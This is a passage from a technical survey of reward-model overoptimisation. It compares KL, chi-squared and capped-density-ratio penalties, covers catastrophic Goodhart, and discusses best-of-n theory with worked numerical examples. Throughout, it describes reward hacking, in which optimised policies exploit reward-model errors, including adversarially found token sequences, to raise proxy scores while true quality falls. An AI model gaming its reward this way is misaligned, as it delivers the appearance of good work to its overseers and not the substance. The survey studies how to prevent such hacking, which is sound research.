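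A small example shows why that matters. Suppose that half of the reference policy's answers are correct. Correct answers have a gold reward of 1 and normal errors with variance 1, while incorrect answers have a gold reward of 0 and normal errors with variance 1.5. The errors average zero in both groups, so the reward model isn't biased towards either. Under the KL solution, the odds of a correct answer are multiplied by

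$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}-\frac{1.5-1}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

The first term is the advantage of a higher average score and the second is the advantage of a wider spread. The second grows faster as $\beta$ shrinks:

| $\beta$ | Average proxy reward | Correct answers | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 68% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 73% | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 50% | 10.0 |
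| 0.2 | 7.2 | 22% | 17.5 |

Overoptimisation occurs here even though the errors are unbiased and normally distributed. Most of the very highest-scoring answers are wrong, because there are more wrong answers and so more chances for one to get an extreme error.

Here the penalty does protect against noisy scores. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 gets the most correct answers because it keeps the policy from moving too far. This is similar to early stopping, to which Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect in their experiments. But $\beta$ is hard to choose, because the best value depends on the two groups' means and variances, and a developer needs to know which answers are correct to measure them. A developer also can't tell from the proxy reward when the policy has moved too far, because the reward rises all the way down the table.

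### Heavy-tailed errors

The error may instead have heavy tails. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Power laws such as $1/t^2$ are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed. With a heavy-tailed error, the average of $\exp(e/\beta)$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so the cancellation that protected quality fails and the penalised objective has no maximum.

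*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The result extends from distributions of scores to language models because a model builds its answer by appending tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text.

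The proof takes all the answers that score above a high threshold $t$ and multiplies their probabilities by a common factor, so that they total $c/t$. Those answers then contribute at least $c/t \times t = c$ to the average score. The KL divergence is about $c/t$ times the log of that factor. For a heavy tail, the log grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises.

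Take a tail in which the probability of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Only one answer in a trillion scores above 1,000,000. Raise that probability to 0.00001, and the average reward goes up by at least 10. The cost is

$$0.00001\times\log\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-12}}\approx 0.00016\text{ nats}$$

and slightly less once the other answers' small loss of probability is included. With a threshold of a billion and a probability of 0.00000001, the same gain costs about 0.0000002 nats. (The chi-squared divergence of the first change is about 100, which is the reason for interest in chi-squared penalties.)

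An exponential tail, where the probability of scoring above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, is the boundary case between heavy and light tails. Raising the average score by 10 through answers that score above 1,000 means giving those answers a probability of 1%, which requires a KL divergence of about 9.9 nats. Using answers with even higher scores doesn't reduce that divergence. With a normal tail, the required divergence grows as the answers' scores get higher.

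Noisy scores can raise the average reward substantially with little KL divergence, even though training might never encounter a one-in-a-trillion answer. A million samples from the $1/t^2$ tail should include about one score above 1,000. Giving such answers a probability of 1% raises the average reward by at least 10 and adds 0.08 nats of KL divergence. With a perfect reward model and normally distributed gold rewards of variance 1, the same divergence would raise the average gold reward by 0.4.

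Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. If gold reward is light-tailed, a policy whose KL is near zero can't have a gold reward much above the reference policy's, even as its proxy reward goes to infinity. The name is a little misleading, because in the last example 99 answers in 100 are as good as before, and the failure is mostly that training achieved nothing. Whether it is worse depends on what the remaining answers contain.

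Other policies also score well on the penalised objective. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to raise both the reward and the KL, in which case quality might improve too. They are more worried about developers who adjust the penalty to hold KL at a fixed target. They argue informally, without a theorem, that when the KL budget is limited and the proxy reward is already large, making the exploits more extreme adds more reward than improving the ordinary answers, so optimisation favours sacrificing quality.

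### What light tails guarantee

Kwa and colleagues prove that a light-tailed reward can rise only by a limited amount at any given KL, and that this limit goes to zero as the KL does. A policy therefore can't exploit the reward for a large gain while staying very close to the reference. This bound limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that gold reward improves. To guarantee that, they also assume that error and gold reward are independent. Then, if gold reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

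The cancellation argument for independent errors gives the same conclusion if the error's tail shrinks faster than every exponential, a restriction that the paper's theorem omits. The paper's definition of light tails includes the exponential distribution, but if the error has the tail $e^{-t}$, the penalised objective has no maximum when $\beta \le 1$.

Kwa and colleagues find a similar division when they replace the KL penalty with selection, accepting any answer whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of gold reward, the accepted answers' expected gold reward returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. This is because a very high proxy reward is then nearly always due to an enormous error, so it carries hardly any information about quality. Suppose gold reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1,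 and the error has the $1/t^2$ tail. Answers with a proxy reward above 10 have an expected gold reward of about 0.2, and those above 100 about 0.02. With a normal error of variance 1, the figures would be about 5 and 50.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) found the same division in simulations of best-of-n with independent and correlated errors added to a bounded gold reward. With normal errors, gold reward kept rising up to the largest $n$ tested, 512. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levelled off. With Student-t errors, which have power-law tails, it began to fall at every correlation tested when the tails were heaviest (2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom). With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at $n=512$, although the theory predicts an eventual fall. So a heavy tail can be harmless over the range of $n$ that developers use.

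Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. It is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality, as the example of correct and incorrect answers shows. Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample, in which gold reward is normal and only answers with a gold reward between $-1$ and 1 have errors, which are normal with mean zero and variance 4. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers. As the threshold rises, expected gold reward approaches 1, because selection favours the top of the mediocre range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their example still shows that gold reward can stay bounded when it would grow without limit if errors were independent.

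### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's answers.

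Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence found scored about 2.6 points above the average for Llama's texts, and its log-probability under Llama was about $-1{,}340$. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could return only answers in the top 1 in 630,000 by score. This exploit therefore requires far too much divergence to be the kind that the theorem describes.

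These tests leave considerable doubt. The search covered a tiny part of a space of more than $10^{2000}$ sequences. Sixteen thousand samples provide little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and reinforcement learning can reach much rarer outputs. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed, because a heavy tail in the error could in principle offset one in the gold reward. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) adds that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, or check whether such a fit stays stable as the threshold changes.

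More recent measurements mostly agree with theirs. *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal, with occasional outliers. The troublesome ones were low scores, which optimisation avoids. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on attempts at competition mathematics problems. The full distributions were skewed and often had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal tail in all the reported cases. Those cases covered only a handful of problems, and the top 20% is not very far into the tail.

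Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) seem to disagree in *Best-of-Tails* because they define a heavy tail differently. They report tails that range from light to heavy across 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each, but they scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. A bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed in the sense used by Kwa and colleagues. Their result does show that the shape of the score distribution varies a great deal between prompts, so a single $\beta$ is unlikely to suit all of them.

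Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also accept that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavier tails, they took the scores from a small reward model, raised the size of each to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the result. The answers stay in the same order, but at the sixth power a score of 2 becomes 64 and a score of 3 becomes 729.

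With the transformed scores, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the gold reward, measured by a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. The two rewards did not separate in this way with the original scores and a KL penalty. The transformation also makes high scores much larger relative to a fixed $\beta$, so a weaker effective penalty may explain part of the collapse. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed random noise to the scores instead of transforming them.

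Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with the reassuring measurements. They trained a policy to attack a frozen Skywork reward model by passing it token sequences directly, without the prompt or any requirement that the text make sense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than normal. A second reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. The scores came from a policy trained to find weaknesses, so they are not evidence about the tail under the reference policy, which the theorem concerns. They do show that sampling ordinary answers can miss errors that an optimiser can find.

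Heavy tails therefore seem an unlikely explanation for overoptimisation in best-of-n at moderate $n$, which selects only among the kind of answers that these studies sampled. The question remains open for reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues think the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably came from dependence between error and quality, although they say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

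### A bound for reward shift and clipped penalties

Independence and tail shape are hard to verify, so it is useful to have a guarantee that assumes neither. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the penalised objective as a developer measures it and the same objective computed with gold rewards and the exact KL. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. With high probability, the gap is at most

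$$\text{sampling error}+\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\times\;\text{RMS error}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big]$$

The sampling error comes from using a finite number of prompts and answers. In the middle term, the RMS error is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the kind of data it was trained on, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's prompts and answers from that data. Developers estimate the KL from sampled log-ratios $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which they often clip to $\pm\tau$ to keep training stable. The last term is $\beta$ times the average amount clipped off.

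The middle term quantifies the idea that a reward model is trustworthy only near its training data. For best-of-n with continuous scores and training data from the reference policy, $1+\chi^2$ equals $n^2/(2n-1)$, and the RMS error is multiplied by its square root. At $n=16$ the multiplier is 2.9, so an RMS error of 0.1 allows an average error of at most 0.29 in the selected answers. At $n=200$ the multiplier is 10 and the bound is 1, which is uninformative for a reward between 0 and 1.

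Such a bound has to cover the worst arrangement of errors, in which the policy moves to exactly the answers that the reward model overrates most. Independent noise is much milder than that. In the normal example with $s=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the multiplier is $e^4$, or about 55, so this part of the bound allows an average error of about 55, while the optimised policy's actual average error is 2.

Tang and colleagues recommend a clipping threshold that balances the last term against the sampling error. With 10,000 prompts, one answer to each and 95% confidence, their rule clips about 6% of the log-ratios. The rule is designed to make the measured objective accurate, but it may be poor at containing reward errors. Once an answer's log-ratio exceeds $\tau$, making the answer more likely no longer raises its clipped log-ratio. The answers with the largest log-ratios include those that a large reward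 error has made more likely. In the heavy-tailed example, the exploited answers have a log-ratio of about 16, so clipping at 5 would cut the already tiny penalty for exploiting them by more than two thirds.

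## Theory: objectives that limit the effect of a single wrong score

Under a KL penalty, an answer's odds grow exponentially with its score, so one badly overrated answer can take over a policy even if the reference policy almost never gives it. Other penalties and some transformations of the reward make the response to a high score linear, or put a ceiling on it. To compare them, write $w(y)$ for the density ratio, the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The average error of the new policy's answers is

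$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,e]$$

An error $e$ does damage only if the same answer has a large density ratio $w$. The methods in this section all restrict $w$, and those that restrict it less must assume more about $e$.

### Which errors each constraint can contain

Suppose the errors average zero under the reference policy and have standard deviation $s$ there. For a KL constraint, a standard result (the Donsker-Varadhan inequality) gives, for every $\beta>0$,

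$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\,e(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The last term is finite only if the average of $\exp(e/\beta)$, an exponential moment of the error, is finite. For a normal error, the best choice of $\beta$ gives a bound of $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With $s=1$ and a KL of 4 nats, the bound is 2.83, while the actual average error in the earlier normal example is 2. A heavy-tailed error has no finite exponential moment, so a KL constraint does not limit the error.

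A chi-squared constraint needs much less. Because $w$ averages 1 and $e$ averages 0 under the reference policy, subtracting 1 from $w$ changes nothing, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality does the rest:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,e]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w-1)\,e]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(w-1)^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}e^2}=s\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

The derivation uses only the error's variance. The error may depend on quality in any way.

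Suppose, for example, that an error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A policy can add 10 to its average score by giving answers with errors above 1,000,000 a probability of 0.00001. Its KL divergence is then only about 0.0003 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. Raising the threshold for the same gain makes the KL smaller still and the chi-squared divergence larger. The $1/t^2$ tail from the previous section is the boundary case, where the variance is barely infinite and the chi-squared divergence for the same gain stays near 100 however high the threshold.

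The strictest constraint caps the density ratio at $M$ for every answer. The average size of the error can then grow to at most $M$ times its value under the reference policy, so that value only has to be finite. If the developer cares about win rate rather than average reward, it doesn't even have to be finite, because the relevant error is how often the reward model puts two answers in the wrong order.

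| Constraint on the policy | What must be true under the reference policy | Largest possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| KL of $D$ nats | error has an exponential moment | $s\sqrt{2D}$, if the error is normal |
| Chi-squared divergence of $X$ | error has a finite standard deviation $s$ | $s\sqrt{X}$ |
| Density ratio at most $M$ | error has a finite average size $a$ | $M\,a$ |
| Density ratio at most $M$, judged by win rate | reward model misorders a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs | $M\,\varepsilon$ |

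Capping the density ratio at $M$ also limits the chi-squared divergence to $M-1$ and the KL to $\log M$. The reverse doesn't hold, since a policy with a small KL can have a very large density ratio on a few answers.

### One overrated answer

Suppose the reference policy gives one answer with probability 0.001. That answer has a gold reward of $-5$, but the reward model scores it 10. Every other answer has a gold reward and a proxy reward of 0. The strength of each method is set so that a one-point advantage over these other answers multiplies an answer's probability by about $e$, or 2.72.

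- With a KL penalty this means $\beta=1$. The bad answer's weight is $0.001\times e^{10}=22.0$ against 0.999 for all the others, so its probability is 95.7%.
- With a chi-squared penalty, the optimal density ratio is a straight line in the score, cut off at zero:

$$w(y)=\max\!\Big(0,\;1+\frac{r(y)-\mu}{2\beta}\Big)$$

  where $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The slope has to be $e-1=1.72$ per point, so $2\beta=0.58$. The bad answer's density ratio is 18.2 and its probability 1.8%.
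- With a KL penalty on the sigmoid reward $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ and a reference answer that scores 0, a one-point advantage is worth $0.731-0.5=0.231$, so $\beta=0.231$. A ten-point advantage is worth only 0.49995, which multiplies the odds by 8.7.
- With a cap of $M=e$, the top-scoring answer gets 2.72 times its reference probability and no more.

| Method | Probability of the bad answer | Average gold reward |
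|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | $-0.005$ |
| KL penalty | 95.7% | $-4.78$ |
| Chi-squared penalty | 1.8% | $-0.09$ |
| KL penalty on a sigmoid reward | 0.9% | $-0.04$ |
| Density ratio capped at 2.72 | 0.3% | $-0.01$ |

If the reward model had scored the bad answer 20 instead of 10, that answer's probability would be 99.9998% under the KL penalty and 3.5% under the chi-squared penalty. The other two would hardly change. But at a score of about 582, the chi-squared penalty's straight line would give the bad answer all of the probability.

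A developer could also reduce the answer's probability with a stronger KL penalty. Reducing it to 1.8% requires $\beta=3.4$, at which a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by only 1.34. The KL penalty can therefore protect against this answer, but only by removing most of the effect of the reward model's correct scores.

The example is unfair in one respect, because a policy that ignored the reward model altogether would do best. In a fairer version, the other answers' gold rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, and the reward model scores all of those answers correctly. The proxy now has a high correlation with gold reward, 0.89. But with the same settings, the KL-penalised policy still gives the bad answer 93% of the time, and its average gold reward is $-4.6$. The chi-squared policy gives the bad answer 1.8% of the time and has an average gold reward of 0.98. The capped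 policy's average is 1.01.

### Proxies that correlate with quality

The straight line has a useful consequence. As long as the chi-squared penalty is strong enough that no answer's probability reaches zero, the gain in gold reward is exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\text{proxy},\text{gold})}{2\beta}$$

So the policy improves whenever proxy and gold reward are positively correlated among the reference policy's own answers. An error that is uncorrelated with quality has no effect on the gain, even if it isn't independent of quality. Under a KL penalty, errors cancel in this way only if they are fully independent of quality. In the earlier example of correct and incorrect answers, where the errors weren't independent of quality, a strong chi-squared penalty would have raised the share of correct answers almost as much as with a perfect reward model. A weak penalty would not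 have, because as $\beta$ goes to zero the policy again puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on this correlation. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward under a base policy, and they speak of reward hacking when optimisation leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Their main theorem is

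$$\frac{\text{gold gain}}{\sigma_{\text{gold}}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where the two $\sigma$'s are standard deviations under the base policy. One can derive it in two steps. Measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals $\rho$ times the gold reward plus a leftover part that is uncorrelated with gold and has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument, the leftover part can contribute at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ to the proxy gain, so the rest must be real.

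In the example with normally varying answers, the theorem guarantees that the chi-squared policy has a gold gain of at least 0.68, and the actual gain is 0.98. For the KL-penalised policy, the theorem only rules out a loss greater than 4.8, and the actual loss is 4.6.

The theorem becomes a practical test for best-of-n, because its chi-squared divergence depends only on $n$ when scores are continuous. If the proxy scores of the reference policy's answers are normal, the expected proxy gain is known as well. The correlation that guarantees an improvement, whatever the shape of the errors, is then as follows:

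| $n$ | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.59 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.99 |

These figures assume the worst arrangement of errors, so a reward model that falls short of them may still help. Moderate best-of-n is safe with a mediocre reward model, but sampling 1,000 answers has a guarantee only if the reward model is nearly perfect.

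Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing the KL penalty with $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda=\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. They explain the difference intuitively by treating both divergences as averages of a per-answer penalty over the new policy's answers. For an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely, this penalty is 6.9 under KL and 999 under chi-squared.

Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the gold reward. The base policy had a gold reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median gold reward over five runs was 16.81 under KL and 16.94 under chi-squared. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread among the KL runs (0.27), so the experiment is much stronger evidence for using a penalty than for choosing chi-squared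 over KL. However, they also find that chi-squared works over a wider range of coefficients.

For multi-step tasks, they argue that the penalty should apply to the situations a policy brings about as well as to its choice in each situation. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could stay close to the base policy at every decision, giving slightly less insulin each time, and still drive the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are the same when the task is a single answer to a single prompt.

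### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, bring the same idea to DPO, which has no explicit penalty to replace. They start from a mixed penalty, $\beta(\tfrac12\chi^2+\mathrm{KL})$, and solve for the reward as Rafailov and colleagues did for KL alone. The result is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+Z(x),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

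The term $Z(x)$ cancels in a comparison, as before. Chi-squared preference optimisation therefore keeps the DPO loss and replaces each $\log z$ with $z+\log z$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\Big[\beta\,\phi\big(w(y_w)\big)-\beta\,\phi\big(w(y_l)\big)\Big]\right)$$

Here $w$ is the density ratio and $R$ is the largest possible reward. The clip keeps the bracketed term between $-2R$ and $2R$. The mixture includes the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can push an answer's probability to exactly zero, and the reward can't be recovered from a probability of zero.

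The extra $z$ reduces how far the policy has to move to fit a given preference. Suppose the losing answer keeps its reference probability and the data imply a reward gap of $10\beta$. Under DPO, the winner has to become about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. Under the new loss, it has to become only 8.8 times as likely, because $8.8+\log 8.8\approx 11$ and subtracting the loser's 1 leaves 10. The clip also gives the new loss a finite stopping point when an answer has won its only comparison, which the DPO loss lacks.

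The guarantee compares the trained policy with any target policy $\pi^*$ that one might have wanted. With $N$ comparisons and a well-chosen $\beta$, the shortfall in average gold reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant, at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},\qquad C^{\pi^*}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+\chi^2(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

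Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent, and $V$ is the range of rewards those policies imply. $C^{\pi^*}$ measures coverage, which is how well the reference policy's answers cover the target policy's. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are good and the target picks among them in proportion to their reference probabilities, $C^{\pi^*}=10$. If only one answer in 1,000 is good, $C^{\pi^*}=1{,}000$, and the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons.

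The new method's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the target policy. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent, which may be one that produces nonsense no annotator ever saw. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a problem in which the new method's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ comparisons, while DPO's shrinks like $1/\log N$ even with the best $\beta$. Ignoring constants, reaching a shortfall of 0.1 takes 100 comparisons with the new method and about 22,000 with DPO. DPO does badly in this problem because a $\beta$ small enough to act on good scores also inflates the probability of unseen answers exponentially.

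The bound is too large to be useful as a number, because the factor $e^{2R}$ is already about 22,000 when $R=5$. This factor reflects the difficulty of measuring large reward gaps from Bradley-Terry comparisons. The theorem also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the ideal policy, and that both answers in every comparison came from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no method can have a guarantee that depends only on the target's coverage. The best $\beta$ depends on that coverage, which nobody knows in advance.

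They tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts, with three runs per setting. Win rates, in per cent, were:

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The large gap at $\beta=0.005$ is partly due to the new method's design. It adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, so at any given $\beta$ it penalises departures from the reference policy more strongly. With each method at its best setting, the results are 56.5 and 55.8, a difference well within the standard errors. In this experiment the chi-squared version performed far better when badly tuned, but it did not clearly produce a better policy when both methods were well tuned.

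### Best-of-n when the goal is average reward

Best-of-n already limits the effect of a single score. Its density ratio to the reference policy is $nF^{n-1}$, where $F$ is the share of that policy's answers that score lower. The ratio never exceeds $n$ and depends only on an answer's rank, so a top-ranked answer gets the same ratio whether its score is 10 or 10,000. At $n=16$, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely, and one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely.

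The trouble is that the ceiling rises with $n$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out what that costs. They assume that the reward model has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of a target policy by at most

$$\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

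The first term shrinks as $n$ grows because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second term is the Cauchy-Schwarz bound again, and it grows with $n$ because the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n grows in proportion to $n$. With $C^{\pi^*}=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best $n$ is about 100, where each term is 0.1.

Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below roughly $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}\,\varepsilon$, which is 0.03 in this case, and that on some problems best-of-n can't achieve a shortfall that small with any number of samples. The number of samples controls both how thoroughly best-of-n searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model, and the best value for one is too high or too low for the other.

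Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses the penalty $\beta$ alone to set how far to trust the scores. It draws $n$ answers and uses their scores to estimate $\mu$ in the straight-line formula for the chi-squared policy. It then considers each answer in turn, accepts it with a probability proportional to its value on that line, and returns the first one accepted. For any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds for every large enough $n$, and with the right $\beta$ it matches the best possible rate. The same procedure would be impractical for a KL penalty, because the number of samples needed would grow exponentially in $1/\beta$ rather than linearly.

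The experiments compared pessimism with best-of-n, using $n=8{,}192$, on three sets of maths and science questions. They used four reward models, with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as the reference policy. Pessimism had the higher average accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations of question set and reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. Most of the other differences were within the error bars. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it used the best $\beta$ for each task, while best-of-n used the same very large $n$ throughout.

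Tuning $n$ requires some knowledge of gold rewards. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, found that on GSM8K the average proxy reward kept rising with $n$ while accuracy peaked and then fell. They estimate the gold reward at each $n$ from logged answers with known outcomes, and one of their rules for choosing $n$ uses $n=1$ unless a larger value gives a statistically reliable improvement.

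### Best-of-n when the goal is win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by using a different measure of success, the win rate against the reference policy under gold rewards, with ties counting as half a win. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error $\varepsilon$, the probability that it orders two answers from the reference policy wrongly. Calling a tie where there is none, or missing a tie, counts as half an error.

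These two choices fit together neatly. A policy's proxy win rate and its gold win rate differ only on pairs that the reward model misorders. Moving from the reference policy to a policy with density ratios of at most $M$ makes any such pair at most $M$ times as likely to come up. So

$$|\text{gold win rate}-\text{proxy win rate}|\le M\,\varepsilon$$

An error of a million points counts for no more than the comparisons it reverses.

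Their bound for best-of-n has two terms. Up to a constant, its gold win rate falls short of a target policy's by at most

$$n\,\varepsilon\,\log\frac1\varepsilon\;+\;\mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The first term is the loss from overoptimisation and grows with $n$. The second, $\mathcal{E}_M=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(w^*-M)_+]$, is the part of the target's probability that lies above $M$ times the reference probability, where $w^*$ is the target's density ratio. In the earlier example, the target gives only the best 10% of the reference policy's answers. Its density ratio is 10 on those answers, so a cap of $M=5$ excludes half of its probability, and a cap of 10 or more excludes none.

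The proof replaces the target with its closest capped version, which loses $\mathcal{E}_M$. Rejection sampling from the reference policy can imitate the capped version, and the probability that $n$ samples are not enough falls like $e^{-n/M}$. Best-of-n has at least as high a proxy win rate as any other way of choosing among the same samples. Its density ratio is at most $n$, so converting its proxy wins into gold wins loses at most $n\varepsilon$.

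Sriraman and Block then prove a matching lower bound. For any rule that chooses using only samples and proxy scores, there is some problem on which the shortfall is at least a constant times the smallest value of $M\varepsilon+\mathcal{E}_M$. Best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is therefore optimal for win rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

It still gets worse if $n$ is too large, so they propose a small change. Draw $n$ answers, keep the fraction $1/M$ with the highest proxy rewards, and return one of those at random. With $n=1{,}000$ and $M=10$, that means a random pick from the top 100. They show that as $n$ grows this rule approaches the policy that maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty on $\mathcal{E}_M$. Its shortfall is at most a constant times

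$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+M\,\varepsilon+\frac1n$$

and extra samples can now only improve the bound. In the earlier case of 1,000 answers with the worst one scored highest, this rule returns the worst answer only about 1% of the time at $M=10$, however large $n$ is.

The rule also achieves a higher proxy win rate than best-of-n under the same cap on the density ratio. With a cap of 10, picking from the top tenth ($M=10$) has a proxy win rate of $1-1/(2M)=95\%$, against $10/11$, or 91%, for best-of-10. However, it needs many more samples. Sriraman and Block expect developers to keep using ordinary best-of-n where they don't mind tuning it, since $M$ needs tuning too.

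One can turn the inequality into a guaranteed win rate of $1-1/(2M)-M\varepsilon$ with unlimited samples. The best cap is $M=1/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$:

| Pairs misordered | Best $M$ | Guaranteed gold win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 | 96% |
| 1% | 7.1 | 86% |
| 5% | 3.2 | 68% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 55% |
| 12.5% | 2 | 50% |

If the reward model misorders more than 12.5% of pairs, this inequality no longer guarantees an improvement over the reference policy. In many settings, reward models probably exceed that rate and still help, because not all of their mistakes involve the answers they rank highest. The theory therefore explains why a cap works but gives little help in choosing one.

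### The dispute over best-of-n

Adam Block is an author of both analyses, and the theorems don't contradict each other. They disagree about which assumptions describe language models.

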